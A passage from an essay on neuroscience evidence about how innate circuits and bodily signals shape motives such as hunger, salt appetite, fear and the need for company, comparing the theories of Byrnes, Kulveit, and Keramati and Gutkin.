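The exponent *k* determines how quickly new types appear as regions get larger. They propose that it is well below 1 in learning regions and above 1 in steering regions. If *k* were 0.2, a region with ten times as many neurons would have only about 1.6 times as many types. If *k* were 1.1, it would have nearly 13 times as many. (These values of *k* are only illustrations, and no region could keep to an exponent above 1 indefinitely, because it would end up with more types than neurons.)

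Swallowing shows why a steering region might need so many cell types. A circuit in the brainstem has to activate dozens of muscles in the right order while adjusting to breathing and to what is in the mouth and stomach. No other behaviour needs quite the same circuit. By contrast, over about 6 million years, the cortex of our ancestors doubled in size compared with that of chimpanzees, mostly by adding copies of existing cell types.

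The atlases fit Byrnes's view, but much of the variety in cell types may belong to reflexes such as swallowing, which isn't a goal, and to the control of internal organs. The small number of cell types in the cortex doesn't show that it lacks innate content, because Shuvaev and colleagues' network had useful innate wiring without any specialised types of unit. The atlases also fit Kulveit's view, since he too thinks the older control systems contain a great deal of inherited machinery.

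Electrical stimulation provides more direct evidence about motives. Chen and Macosko cite case studies in which stimulating the midbrain or hypothalamus made people feel despair or shame, or become extremely generous. This suggests that these regions contribute to social emotions, although the current may also have affected fibres passing through them. Chen and Macosko thank Byrnes for inspiring the idea of the two subsystems and for helping with the writing, so their interpretation does not independently support his.

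They also thank the researcher Adam Marblestone, who presents Byrnes's theory in Asterisk. Marblestone proposed in 2016 that evolution gave the brain many specialised training signals, and he points to examples in other animals. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, each sending signals to different parts of the region where flies learn associations. In young songbirds, dopamine neurons respond to how closely a note matches an older tutor's song, but these error signals fade when the bird sings to a mate. A bird has to learn its tutor's song, so its reward depends partly on something learned, as Byrnes's theory requires.

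Marblestone also describes a computer model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman (2012) that started with a detector for things that make other things move, and used it to learn to recognise hands. Because people usually look at what their hands are doing, it could then learn to work out where someone was looking. The model shows that a crude innate cue can lead to a fairly abstract concept, but it doesn't show that infants learn this way. Marblestone himself calls Byrnes's theory "far from validated in its details" and thinks testing it would take several years and some very large brain-mapping projects.

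### Where Byrnes and Kulveit disagree

Byrnes and Kulveit would explain the walk to the bakery similarly. Both think older circuits detect the shortage of fuel and learned predictions connect that shortage with bread. They disagree more clearly about motives that don't begin with a bodily need.

Byrnes thinks, for example, that a circuit in the hypothalamus produces laughter when there are mild signs of danger, such as tickling, but no reason to think the danger is serious. An assessor then learns to predict laughter in more complicated situations, such as jokes. The circuit may well use information from the body, but it also depends on what the animal sees, hears and feels on its skin. It doesn't keep any bodily variable within a workable range. The experiments on social isolation in rodents also fit this broader list of drives.

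Kulveit and Byrnes also disagree about what the signals do. Kulveit thinks a cold person acts to fulfil a fixed expectation, whereas Byrnes thinks her steering circuits make the thought of a sweater more attractive and reward her for putting it on. Byrnes agrees that the cortex builds its world model by predicting what the senses will detect, but he doesn't think it follows that people are motivated to make their predictions come true.

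Bodily feelings are still important to Byrnes's theory of social motives. Ahmed's steering circuits can respond to Zoe's tension because they already have a signal for tension in his own body. This is close to Kulveit's idea that the old control systems and the learned world model need to share only a few important variables. But in Byrnes's version those variables can describe someone else, and Ahmed's reward for comforting Zoe doesn't depend on correcting anything in his own body.

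Byrnes also doubts that hunger works like a thermostat. He argues this in a reply to *The Mind in the Wheel*, SlimeMoldTimeMold's essay series that explains most of psychology by feedback loops with set points. His main example is AgRP neurons, a group of hunger cells in the hypothalamus. A hormone from the empty stomach excites them, while hormones from a full gut and from fat cells inhibit them. When active, they make food more attractive, probably contribute to the feeling of hunger, affect pain tolerance, and reduce the energy spent on keeping warm. Byrnes agrees that this is feedback, but he can't find a clear set point in it, or a component that compares the body's actual state with a desired one. In July 2026 he added a reference to work on "settling points", the balances between opposing influences that Keramati and Gutkin's model already allows for.

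This is a good objection to a literal thermostat in the brain, but Byrnes's argument about pleasure is more serious for Keramati and Gutkin. He accepts that correcting an imbalance is one important cause of pleasure. But people also enjoy beautiful views and being licked by a puppy, and saying they had a shortage of views or puppies explains nothing. Byrnes doesn't need an exception like the bonus Keramati and Gutkin added for tasty food, because in his view reward is whatever the innate circuits treat as good, and relieving hunger is only one example.

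## What hunger, thirst and salt appetite show

Kulveit, Byrnes, and Keramati and Gutkin all expect an animal that is short of fuel to look for food. They disagree about whether the shortage violates a fixed expectation in the brain, makes food more attractive, or makes relief rewarding. Hunger is useful for comparing these ideas because neuroscientists can record the cells that produce it, and turn them on with light, in living mice.

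### Turning hunger on

When researchers silence or destroy AgRP neurons, the hunger cells in the hypothalamus, mice stop eating. *AGRP neurons are sufficient to orchestrate feeding behavior rapidly and without training* (2011) describes the opposite experiment, in which researchers made these neurons sensitive to light and stimulated them in mice that were full. Activating only 800 of the neurons made the mice eat voraciously within minutes. The effect grew when the light reached more neurons, flashed more often or stayed on longer. The mice ate rather than drank, although nobody had trained them to connect the light with food.

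These mice didn't need food, so the motive evidently depends on the signal and not on the shortage. We would expect this if the genome specifies a goal through a bodily variable. The experiment doesn't show that mice are born knowing what food is, because these mice had been eating all their lives and could use what they had learned.

*Neurons for hunger and thirst transmit a negative-valence teaching signal* (2015) reports that mice find the activity of AgRP neurons unpleasant and learn to avoid cues that have accompanied it. It draws a similar conclusion about a separate group of neurons that regulate the body's fluids. An animal with such signals would learn to repeat whatever turned them off.

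Keramati and Gutkin's model works this way, since a rise in drive counts as punishment and a fall as reward. But Byrnes's steering circuits could also send such a signal, and Kulveit could call it a prediction error that lasts until the mouse eats or drinks. The result therefore supports the theories' shared claim that innate circuits monitoring the body can train the rest of the brain.

### A signal that falls before the first bite

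The simplest theory of AgRP neurons is that they measure the shortage of fuel. If so, they should become active as fuel runs down, then gradually less active as nutrients from a meal reach the blood. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2015) expected to see this when they recorded the neurons in awake mice for *Sensory detection of food rapidly modulates arcuate feeding circuits*. They gave the neurons a protein that glows more brightly when the cells are active, and measured the glow through an optical fibre.

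After a night without food, each mouse received a pellet of ordinary chow. AgRP activity began to drop as soon as the pellet appeared, and most of the drop took less than a minute. On average, 96 per cent of it was over before the first bite. A rubber stopper of about the same size had little effect. The response also depended on the food and on how hungry the mouse was:

| Mouse | Food | Change in AgRP signal |
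|---|---|---|
| Fasted | Chow | −37% after 5 minutes |
| Fasted | Peanut butter | −54% after 5 minutes |
| Fasted | Peanut butter it could see and smell but not reach | −39% after 2 minutes |
| Fasted | Hidden peanut butter it could only smell | −12% after 1 minute, gone by 8 minutes |
| Fed | Chow | No clear change |
| Fed | Peanut butter | −24% after 5 minutes |

This is a problem for the simple theory because a mouse that has just seen a pellet is as short of fuel as it was a minute earlier. Chen and colleagues suggest that the neurons anticipate the effect of the coming meal and change their activity in advance. A crude formula shows the idea:

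signal = present shortage − food the mouse is about to eat.

Suppose the shortage is 10 and a pellet will supply 4. When the mouse sees the pellet, the signal falls from 10 to 6. If the mouse eats it, the shortage itself falls to 6 and the signal stays at 6. If someone takes the pellet away instead, the expected meal becomes 0 and the signal returns to 10.

Chen and colleagues tested this by removing the food after 2, 10 or 30 minutes. The activity recovered roughly ten times more slowly than it had fallen, and it recovered less in mice that had 30 minutes to eat. Beutler, Chen and colleagues put nutrients directly into the stomach, so that the mice couldn't see, smell or taste them. This also caused a lasting drop in the neurons' activity. The size of the drop depended on the number of calories, not on which nutrients supplied them.

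The formula can also explain the results in fed mice. A full mouse is unlikely to eat chow but may well eat peanut butter, so of the two, only the sight of peanut butter should change the forecast.

Some of the forecasting may be innate. Mice that had never encountered chocolate responded to it the first time, although they might have been generalising from other foods. They responded more than twice as fast by the fourth trial, which suggests they were also learning. *A food-sensitive olfactory circuit drives anticipatory satiety* traces part of the anticipation to smell.

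The drop in AgRP activity resembles the early release of insulin that Sterling used as evidence for allostasis. It also counts against a strict version of the bodily-signal view. If these neurons responded only to signals from inside the body, a pellet across the cage shouldn't affect them. Byrnes's theory explains this more easily, because his Thought Assessors send learned forecasts of food to the hypothalamus. But the recordings don't show where the forecast comes from, so they are better evidence that a forecast exists than that Thought Assessors produce it.

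### Why the mouse still eats

If AgRP activity makes mice eat, and the sight of food reduces that activity, it is puzzling that the mice still eat the food. A minority of the neurons may stay active, which the recordings could miss because the optical fibre measures only an average over many cells. Chen and colleagues doubt that this is the main explanation, because they found the same drop in the AgRP axons that lead to another part of the hypothalamus, and earlier experiments had strongly implicated those axons in eating.

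They suggest that mice learn to eat because finding food turns off an unpleasant signal, which returns if the mouse doesn't eat. After enough experience, finding food and eating it would become a single sequence.

Another explanation, from *Sustained NPY signaling enables AgRP neurons to drive feeding*, is that AgRP neurons release neuropeptide Y, a chemical messenger that keeps promoting eating after the neurons' activity ends. This fits the finding that mice keep eating more than usual for tens of minutes after researchers stop stimulating these neurons with light. If so, a mouse that is eating is acting partly on how hungry it was a little earlier.

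*Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal* argues that the lasting signal makes food more rewarding. This could be true even though mice avoid AgRP activity. A woman walking to the bakery may find her hunger unpleasant, and the same hunger may make the bread taste better. Keramati and Gutkin's model implies both effects.

The fall in activity may also help the mouse learn where to find food. In *Acute inhibition of hunger-sensing AgRP neurons promotes context-specific learning in mice*, turning the neurons off at the right moment led mice to associate a particular place with feeding, while keeping them on throughout the training session did not. A drop in a hunger signal can therefore help give value to a place, though this is only a small part of what leads a person to travel across a town for food.

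### The lever that predicted salt

In most experiments on hunger, the animal has been hungry before, so it may only be repeating what worked last time. Salt allows a stricter test because laboratory rats normally never run short of it. *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (Robinson and Berridge, 2013) used this to test whether an animal can want something it has only ever disliked.

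The researchers fitted 12 rats with tubes that delivered liquid into the mouth. Whenever one metal lever came out of the wall, with its own sound, the rat received water about three times as salty as seawater. A second lever was followed by sugar water, and a third by nothing. The rats didn't have to press anything. After at least 50 pairings, they turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall. They approached the sugar lever and nibbled it.

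One night the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that produce the brain signals of sodium shortage. The next day, they presented the levers without any liquid. The rats had never tasted the salt solution in this state, and it had always disgusted them before. Yet when the salt lever first appeared, they approached, sniffed, grasped and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any previous day.

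The animals were no more interested than before in the sugar lever and almost completely ignored the third one, so the shortage hadn't simply made them excitable. Later that day they received the salt solution again and this time showed signs of enjoying it, such as licking their paws. This didn't make the salt lever any more attractive. Some days later, when their sodium was back to normal, the salt lever lost much of its appeal, although they hadn't tasted the strong solution since the test.

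On the day of the test, the rats approached the lever without tasting anything first, which a learner that only stored the value of past rewards would not have done. Suppose such a learner keeps one number for the lever, and each taste of the solution moves that number a fifth of the way towards how pleasant the taste was. After 50 disgusting tastes, the number is close to −1, and it is still there when the lever appears on the day of the test because nothing has changed it. If the solution now has a value of +1, the number will rise to −0.6 after one taste, −0.28 after two and about −0.02 after three, and will become positive only after the fourth.

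They must have remembered more than how bad the lever was. The most likely explanation is that the lever reminded them of a salty taste, and the value of that taste depended on how much sodium their bodies seemed to need. Robinson and Berridge describe the change with a formula from an earlier model. Leaving out rewards further in the future, it is

value now = stored value + log κ.

Here κ represents the animal's present state. It equals 1 when that state is the same as during training, and since log 1 is 0, the stored value then stays the same. If the stored value is −2 and κ rises to 400, the natural logarithm of κ is about 6 and the lever's value becomes +4. Multiplying the stored value by κ wouldn't work, because a negative value multiplied by a positive κ is still negative.

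But only the salt lever became more attractive, and a single κ for the whole animal would have had that effect on all three levers. So κ has to apply to salt in particular, which requires the rat to remember what the lever predicts. Robinson and Berridge agree that a memory of the taste is essential.

Byrnes's model explains this result the same way it explains why the bakery is attractive only on an empty stomach. The rat predicts salt, and its body's need for sodium determines the value of that prediction. Keramati and Gutkin's reward formula also predicts the rat's behavior if the rat applies it to the taste it expects. But a learner that only added up the rewards it had received would have kept avoiding the lever.

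The result fits less well with Kulveit's idea that learned concepts become tied to bodily variables because the concepts help the brain predict those variables. These rats had never been short of sodium before, so they had no chance to learn that salt ends a shortage. The genome probably supplied the link between the need for sodium and the taste of salt, while the rats learned the link between the taste and the lever. If so, the genome specifies part of the goal through the sense of taste.

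Robinson and Berridge mention other experiments that limit how far we can generalise from this. Rats in their first sodium shortage failed to repeat actions that had previously earned them salt until they had tasted salt in their new state. But rats have also pressed a lever closely associated with salt, returned to a place where they had received it, and drunk more of an almond or banana solution that used to contain it. Robinson and Berridge think a distinctive cue makes the difference. They also grant that learning to like the sugar lever might have made it easier for their rats to find another lever attractive.

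This distinction matters for the walk to the bakery, which may begin in a house with no cue for bread. The smell of baking might change in value as soon as someone gets hungry, as the lever did. A plan made from memory could depend more on how good bread was on earlier occasions. People can also imagine a loaf, and the image might work as a cue, but we can't learn from experiments with levers whether it does.

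Brain measurements leave some doubt about the mechanism. In separate rats, Robinson and Berridge measured Fos, a protein that accumulates in recently active cells. The combination of sodium shortage and the salt lever increased Fos most in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum that receives dopamine. But *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* found that blocking dopamine receptors there had no effect on salt appetite, though it did affect how much water the animals drank. It also found that dopamine neurons' response to salt depends on the body's sodium balance. Dopamine neurons may therefore respond to the value of salt without being necessary for salt appetite, and thirst may depend on them more than salt appetite does.

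### How illness gets blamed on a meal

The salt lever's value changed with the state of the body, but a bodily signal can also change what an animal wants long after the signal has ended. After food poisoning, people and many other animals avoid the flavour of whatever they ate. They can learn this from one experience, even when they fall ill several hours after the meal and the brain has to connect the illness with a flavour that is no longer present.

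In *A neural mechanism for learning from delayed postingestive feedback*, Zimmerman, Bolkan and colleagues (2025) gave mice sweetened grape Kool-Aid. Half an hour later, they injected the mice with lithium chloride, which causes nausea and other symptoms of food poisoning. Two days later, the mice could choose between the drink and water. Mice that had first tasted Kool-Aid on the day they fell ill avoided it, but those that had drunk it on four earlier days without harm still preferred it to water.

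The researchers then recorded individual cells in the central amygdala before, during and after the illness. They found the following sequence:

1. Drinking the new flavour activated 34 per cent of the cells, compared with 11 per cent for water.
2. Almost all these cells became much less active when the mouse stopped drinking.
3. Half an hour later, signals of illness from the brainstem reactivated mainly the cells that had responded to the new flavour.
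4. When the mouse tasted the flavour again days later, the cells that the illness signals had affected most responded more strongly than before.

Even without illness, stimulating the brainstem cells that signal nausea, 30 minutes after the drink, was enough to make mice avoid a new flavour. Destroying those cells impaired learning from real illness.

Zimmerman and colleagues found that the flavour cells do not stay active until the illness arrives, so it is still unclear how the brainstem signal acts on the right cells. In the preprint *A cholinergic eligibility trace facilitates amygdala plasticity in flavour avoidance learning*, Fleming, Pauli and colleagues (2026) propose that acetylcholine helps. Cells in the same part of the brainstem release it into the amygdala both when the animal drinks something new and when it later feels ill. Acetylcholine makes amygdala cells respond more strongly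 for long enough to help bridge the delay between the drink and the illness.

This is a small working solution to the problem that Turner calls information inaccessibility. The genome can't specify in advance which cells will respond to grape Kool-Aid, a flavour mice didn't evolve with. But it can connect the cells that signal nausea to the amygdala and supply a learning rule that affects whichever flavour cells were recently active. Shard theory relies on a similar process, though here it works even when nausea follows the flavour by half an hour.

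A flavour is still much simpler than a concept such as family. It enters through the mouth and nose, which have established pathways to the amygdala. The mice also did not learn to avoid every flavour that came before an illness. Their earlier experience of drinking Kool-Aid safely kept them from learning to avoid it, so what an animal learns from a bodily signal depends on what it already knows.

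Animals can also learn to prefer a food through signals from the gut. *A lateralized pathway for associating nutrients with flavors* (Grove, Hakimi and colleagues, 2025) describes how the brain first estimates a food's nutrients from its flavour, then receives a slower measurement from the gut. The paper identifies a dopamine pathway that specialises in learning from both. This lets the brain detect when a sweet taste has brought no energy, as with saccharin.

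### People without the signal

The clearest human evidence comes from leptin, a hormone from fat cells that inhibits AgRP neurons. *Understanding how discrete populations of hypothalamic neurons orchestrate complicated behavioral states* explains that these neurons have leptin receptors. But the effect is slow. Beutler and colleagues found that leptin didn't immediately change the neurons' activity in mice, whereas nutrients in the stomach did.

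A few people inherit two faulty copies of the leptin gene. Their brains receive no leptin signal however much fat they store, so they seek food relentlessly from early childhood. Treatment with leptin reverses this. Untreated patients' hunger, like that of the mice whose neurons researchers stimulated with light, comes from signaling in the brain rather than a lack of fuel.

Their case is also relevant to the proposal to look for a genetic change that affects one value and nothing else. Leptin deficiency dramatically changes one desire, though it is an imperfect example because it has other effects, including on puberty. Researchers can trace much of the path from the gene to the hormone, to receptors in the hypothalamus, and then to eating. No step requires a circuit that recognises the learned concept of a bakery. Treatment makes patients much less interested in going to bakeries without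 changing what they know about them.

Drugs such as semaglutide imitate another bodily signal, GLP-1, which the gut releases after a meal. Doctors prescribe them for diabetes and obesity, and many people who take them say they think about food less. Researchers have also begun to test whether they reduce alcohol cravings. If they do, that might suggest that signals of fullness influence desires well beyond hunger.

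But GLP-1 drugs might reduce craving in other ways. The brain has its own GLP-1 receptors, so a drug might reduce craving by acting there, without making anyone feel full. These drugs can also cause nausea, which might put people off alcohol much as it put mice off Kool-Aid. And alcohol contains calories, so some of the desire for it may be ordinary appetite. If craving falls just as much in people who notice no change in their bodies as in people who feel fuller, the drug is probably not working through interoception. A reduction in craving for nicotine, which has no calories, would at least rule out the appetite explanation.

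### Why hunger is the easiest case

Hunger fits the bodily-signal view better than most motives. The body has to regulate its fuel even if its brain can't learn concepts, so evolution had useful sensors to build on. Food also passes through the mouth and the gut, which gives the brain two chances to check whether something that looked nourishing was. These checks usually correct a wrong prediction within minutes or hours.

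Even so, the genome seems to use more than signals from inside the body. Salt-depleted rats probably inherited a link between their need for sodium and a particular taste, and hungry mice responded to the smell and sight of food before it could have nourished them. The evidence best fits a mixed account, in which the state of the body largely determines how much food matters at a given moment, and innate tastes and learned predictions determine what counts as food.

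Thirst has many of the same advantages, since a drink soon changes the concentration of the blood. The desire for a promotion has hardly any of them, because the gut can't detect a promotion, no known organ measures how much respect a person has received, and someone may not learn for years whether the new job was worth having. If the genome also specifies the desire for status through the body, it needs some other sensor and a way of learning from feedback that is much slower and less reliable than feedback from a meal.

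## Which innate motives bypass the body, and what happens when bodily feedback is lost

Hunger starts with a change inside the body, but a hawk changes nothing inside a mouse until the mouse sees it, and being alone doesn't lower blood sugar. If Kulveit is right that the genome specifies most goals in terms of bodily variables, fear of predators and the desire for company must either be learned or depend on bodily signals in some way. Researchers can test this by finding out what triggers an innate reaction, and by changing or removing the signals the brain receives from the body.

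### A shadow overhead

In *Rapid Innate Defensive Responses of Mice to Looming Visual Stimuli*, Yilmaz and Meister (2013) put mice one at a time in a box with a screen for a ceiling and a shelter in one corner. After ten minutes, a black disc appeared directly above the mouse and grew to ten times its width in 250 milliseconds, as the outline of a diving bird might. The display repeated this 15 times. In a group of ten mice, most ran for the shelter and the others froze. Three began running before the disc stopped growing. Mice react this way the first time they see the disc.

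Whether mice fled depended on the details of the display. They did not flee within a second from an expanding white disc, a shrinking white disc, a spot that darkened without growing, or a black disc that grew a tenth as fast. A black disc below a transparent floor caused no escapes at all. Mice therefore seem to inherit a detector for dark things that expand quickly overhead.

A change in the body is very unlikely to trigger these reactions. A mouse's heart beats about 11 times a second, so fewer than three beats fit into 250 milliseconds. In that time the brain would have to detect the disc, speed up the heart, sense the change and start the legs moving. *The neural circuits of innate fear* suggests a shorter route, in which the eyes may connect directly to defence systems in the brainstem. Damage to the superior colliculus, the part of the brainstem that Byrnes thinks contains many such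 detectors, impairs these reactions.

Bodily feedback may still affect what happens next. According to *Breathing-driven prefrontal oscillations regulate maintenance of conditioned-fear evoked freezing independently of initiation*, rhythms that breathing produces in the front of the brain help keep a frightened animal frozen but don't make it freeze initially. Those animals had learned their fear, so the result might not apply to freezing caused by the disc. Yilmaz and Meister also noticed that mice of the same strain always fled in their Harvard laboratory, while some froze at Caltech. The researchers suspect that the animals' housing had affected their internal state.

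The reaction takes time to develop. In *Development and experience-dependent modulation of the defensive behaviors of mice*, 11 of 12 16-day-old mice did not run from the disc, although four of the 12 froze. They had opened their eyes only a few days earlier and still moved slowly. Innate circuits can mature after birth, so the reaction's late appearance doesn't show that the mice had learned to be afraid.

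Kulveit could accept all this and say that running from a shadow is only a reflex, whereas his theory is about how goals reach the parts of the brain that learn. A mouse that later avoids the place where it saw the disc has learned to do so, and bodily signals such as a pounding heart might have driven that learning. *A top-down insular cortex circuit crucial for non-nociceptive fear learning* reports that the insula is important for learning fear without pain. But the insula does more than sense the body, so this doesn't establish that bodily signals drive this learning.

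### Faces

Human newborns also have an innate visual bias, though a much weaker one. *Origins of Knowledge* describes experiments by Goren, Johnson and their colleagues in which babies a few hours old followed a moving face-like pattern better than a scrambled face, an upside-down face or a blank shape. The pattern can be as simple as two blobs for eyes above one for a mouth. Morton and Johnson attributed the preference to an inherited mechanism they called CONSPEC, which directs babies' attention towards their caregivers.

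One objection is that a baby a few hours old has already seen several faces. Rosa Salva, Farroni and colleagues (2011) point out in *The Evolution of Social Orienting* that researchers can avoid this problem by testing newly hatched chicks before they see any face. Chicks tested this way also approach face-like patterns.

It is also unclear whether babies prefer faces or just some of the features that faces have. *Perceiving animacy from kinematics* cites evidence that newborns look longer at geometric patterns with more elements in the upper half. *Face perception and processing in early infancy* concludes that several such general preferences could together explain the bias toward faces, without a face-specific mechanism. But *Origins of Knowledge* reports that newborns followed faces better than top-heavy patterns. The preference also seems to disappear temporarily. Most of the studies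 in *Development of Attention to Faces during the First 3 Years* found none between one and three months of age, though it reappeared after about three and a half months.

This dispute matters little for explaining how the genome influences motivation, because a detector for faces and a detector for anything top-heavy would both work through the eyes and usually find a parent.

But a newborn may look at faces without wanting them. The bias might only keep the parent's face in view, and the relief of hunger and cold could then make the face valuable. In that case, the baby would come to want the face mostly because of bodily signals, even though none triggers the looking. Newborn face preference is therefore weaker evidence against Kulveit than imprinting, in which a visual cue makes the chick follow.

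### Being alone

The desire for company looks more like hunger. In *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025) kept adult female mice alone for up to five days, then reunited them with the sisters they had lived with and watched them for ten minutes. The longer the mice had been alone, the more time they spent together. This rebound stopped growing after five days, and an hour of company ended it. It was much stronger in some of the six strains than in others, which suggests that genes affect how badly a mouse needs company.

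The researchers found two groups of neurons in the hypothalamus that seem to control the rebound. One group, the isolation neurons, was active while a mouse was alone and went quiet soon after its sister returned, while the other did the opposite. When the researchers used light to turn on the isolation neurons in mice that already had company, the mice sought more contact and avoided places where the neurons had been turned on. Turning the same neurons off in isolated mice weakened the rebound. Like AgRP neurons, the isolation neurons produce an unpleasant signal that the animal can end by getting what it lacks.

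These neurons need some way to detect company. Liu and colleagues investigated by removing one sense after another, or by providing touch without another mouse:

| What the mice experienced | Effect on the rebound |
|---|---|
| Blindness | About the same |
| Hearing and smelling their sisters through a perforated divider | About as strong as after complete isolation |
| Inability to detect certain pheromones | Normal |
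| A drug that dulled touch, just before the reunion | Lasted longer |
| Lifelong lack of some touch-sensing neurons | Weaker, but still present |
| Thirty trips through a tunnel lined with soft cloth | Weaker afterwards |

Touch was evidently the most important sense. Running through the cloth tunnel inhibited more than 90 per cent of the isolation neurons and excited about 35 per cent of the reunion neurons, though the samples were only 15 and 27 cells. The cloth partly satisfies the need for company without providing any, much as saccharin's sweet taste signals energy without supplying it.

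So the trigger occurs at the skin, and no variable inside the body has to run low. A model with a set point can still describe this need, using something like the amount of recent touch as its variable, so a drive can be homeostatic in form without maintaining the body.

The signal may not pass through the body later either. When the researchers stimulated only the fibres that run from the isolation neurons to the habenula, a region involved in unpleasant emotions, mice avoided the place where they had been stimulated. Stimulating the fibres that run to another part of the hypothalamus made the mice eat less but was not unpleasant. This suggests that connections within the brain can make loneliness feel bad. But Liu and colleagues did not prevent the body from reacting, so they can't rule out that it contributes. They also found that oxytocin, which acts in the brain and as a hormone in the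 blood, helps to produce the rebound.

In people, touch can't be the only way to detect company. Mason, Reder and colleagues (2024), in *Congenital absence of touch does not preclude normal cognitive and socioemotional development*, describe a woman they call Kim, who has never been able to feel touch, temperature or pain on the surface of her body. She behaves normally with many kinds of people and recognises emotions in herself and others. This is one case in a preprint, but it is enough to show that a person can develop a normal social life without touch. The human genome may use several cues for company, or touch may matter more to mice than to people.

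### Panic and a racing heart

A bodily signal is sufficient for a motive if producing the signal alone produces the motive, and necessary if the motive disappears without it. It could also just make the motive stronger or weaker. People often treat evidence for one of these roles as evidence for another.

Carbon dioxide provides the best evidence that a bodily signal can be sufficient to produce an emotion. It builds up in the blood when someone can't breathe properly, so it is a good sign of suffocation. In *Carbon Dioxide Inhalation Induces Dose-Dependent and Age-Related Negative Affectivity*, Griez, Colasanti and colleagues (2007) had 64 healthy people inhale air containing 0, 9, 17.5 or 35 per cent carbon dioxide. The higher the concentration, the worse they felt, and what they felt matched the psychiatric definition of panic.

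In *Fear and panic in humans with bilateral amygdala damage* (2013), Feinstein, Buzza and colleagues gave the strongest carbon dioxide mixture to three people with damage to the amygdala on both sides of the brain. Such people often show little fear of external threats. All three had panic attacks. The University of Iowa's *New study contends different areas of brain responsible for external versus internal* (2013) describes them gasping and trying to tear off their masks. Afterwards they said the sensations were completely new. One of the researchers, John Wemmie, had expected no panic because he had found that the amygdala detects carbon dioxide in mice. Only three of 12 people without brain damage panicked, according to the British Psychological Society, and the patients showed no anxiety while they waited for the gas.

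This fits well with Kulveit's account, in which the sight of a lion frightens people by changing their bodies. The patients' bodies may no longer react to external threats, but the patients may still feel afraid once their bodies change. Byrnes's theory could explain the result just as easily, because it allows circuits in the brainstem to detect suffocation without the learned predictors in the amygdala. The experiment shows that fear can start inside the body, but a healthy person's fear of a lion might start another way.

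Carbon dioxide also acts directly on the brain, so it doesn't isolate the effect of signals from the rest of the body. For this reason, Khalsa, Feinstein and colleagues (2016), in *Panic Anxiety in Humans with Bilateral Amygdala Lesions*, gave two of the same patients, identical twins, injections of isoproterenol. This drug resembles adrenaline and acts mainly outside the brain, causing a pounding heart and shortness of breath. At the highest dose both twins became more anxious, but only one panicked. The twin who panicked rated her breathlessness 10 out of 10, while her sister felt none. Fifteen healthy women all noticed some breathlessness, and four of them panicked.

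A bodily signal was therefore enough to cause panic in some people, but not in most. Only one of the twins panicked, which suggests that the brain has to sense a particular change, though a comparison of two people can't establish this.

Hsueh, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Cardiogenic control of affective behavioural state*, changed only the heart rate of mice. They used a virus to make the heart muscle sensitive to light, then put the mice in small vests with a lamp on the chest. Flashes from the lamp could drive the heart at 900 beats a minute. In the behavioural tests, they did this for half a second every two seconds.

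The mice spent just as long on the side of a box where their hearts were made to race as on the other side, which suggests that a racing heart is not frightening in itself. But on a raised maze, they spent less time on the exposed arms than mice without the light-sensitive protein, and they also avoided the middle of an open space. Pacing their hearts at 660 beats a minute, which is within the normal range, had no such effect.

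In another test, thirsty mice had learned to press a lever for water. A racing heart made no difference while the lever was safe. When one press in ten gave a mild shock instead of water, the mice with racing hearts pressed much less, and three of the eight didn't finish the session. Control mice slowed down only when the risk rose to three presses in ten.

These results suggest that the heart rate multiplies a danger the animal has already noticed. In a deliberately simple formula, which Hsueh and colleagues don't propose,

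perceived risk = actual risk × effect of the heart.

Suppose the last term is 1 at a normal heart rate and 3 when the heart races. A safe lever still has a perceived risk of 3 × 0 = 0, while a lever with a 10 per cent chance of a shock seems as risky as one with a 30 per cent chance normally would. If the racing heart *added* 20 percentage points instead, the mouse should fear the safe lever too.

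The effect also depended on the back of the insula. When the researchers silenced it, all six mice with racing hearts finished the session in which one press in ten gave a shock, compared with one of six without silencing. Silencing part of the prefrontal cortex didn't help them finish. Silencing the insula didn't make mice bolder when their hearts were beating normally, so ordinary caution doesn't seem to require this route. The experiment is strong evidence that the heart influences fear, but it shows that a racing heart alone isn't enough to cause avoidance.

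### Living with less feedback

Psychologists have used spinal injuries to study whether emotion needs bodily feedback since George Hohmann's work in the 1960s. A complete injury in the neck cuts off most signals from the trunk and limbs. Several studies in *The role of arousal and motivation in emotional conflict resolution* found that people with such injuries had weaker emotions than before, or less anxiety than healthy people. Those with higher injuries, who lose more feedback, also felt less aroused by sexual pictures than those with lower injuries. However, in a commentary on work by Pistoia and colleagues, *Contribution of Interoceptive Information to Emotional Processing*, Lucci, Sablone and Nista (2016) note that people with complete injuries had difficulty judging how they felt about frightening and angry scenes but recognised emotions in faces normally.

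Other results suggest that losing bodily feedback doesn't always weaken emotion. The paper on breathing and freezing calls the evidence from spinal patients mixed, since some studies found no clear change. It also reports that the physiologist Walter Cannon removed the sympathetic nerves, which speed up the heart in emergencies, without reducing emotional behaviour. *Applying Evolutionary Thinking to the Study of Emotion* argues that feedback from the face and internal organs may intensify feelings but isn't needed to produce them. It cites people with facial paralysis, whose emotions appear normal, and notes that William James himself later withdrew the claim that feedback causes the fear of a bear.

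Even the studies that found weaker emotions don't show that motives need feedback. A serious spinal injury changes much of a person's life, so it might weaken emotions for reasons other than lost feedback. In most of these studies, people also report how strongly they feel about a picture or a scene, which is different from what they want. A man may be less excited by a photograph but still love his children as much as before. Bodily feedback probably affects the strength of some feelings, but there is little evidence about whether people would stop pursuing their goals without it.

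Pure autonomic failure breaks the loop at another point. The disease damages nerves that regulate the heart and blood vessels, so the body reacts less and the brain has less change to sense. Researchers could study whether patients lose their fears, but even completely normal fear wouldn't show that bodily feedback was unnecessary for learning it. Symptoms usually begin in middle age or later, according to *Relationships Between Cardiovascular Autonomic Profile and Work Ability in Patients*, so patients have already had decades to learn what to fear.

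People who have never felt pain provide a better test, because they have lacked the signal since birth. *Clinical features for diagnosis and management of patients with PRDM12 congenital insensitivity* describes five people with an inherited inability to feel pain. They had a full range of emotions, including painful ones, but couldn't tell when food was dangerously hot. One of them also couldn't sense the surrounding temperature and had suffered from overheating and excessive cold.

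Children who cannot feel pain can injure themselves severely. *Optical genome mapping identifies a homozygous deletion in the non-coding region* describes a boy whose family discovered the condition when he was 15 months old, after hot liquid burned his face and body apparently without hurting him. His understanding was normal for his age, but he injured himself repeatedly and fractured his skull several times. This is the best evidence that a motive can depend on a particular bodily signal. A child who feels no pain has little reason to avoid injury, however well he understands other things.

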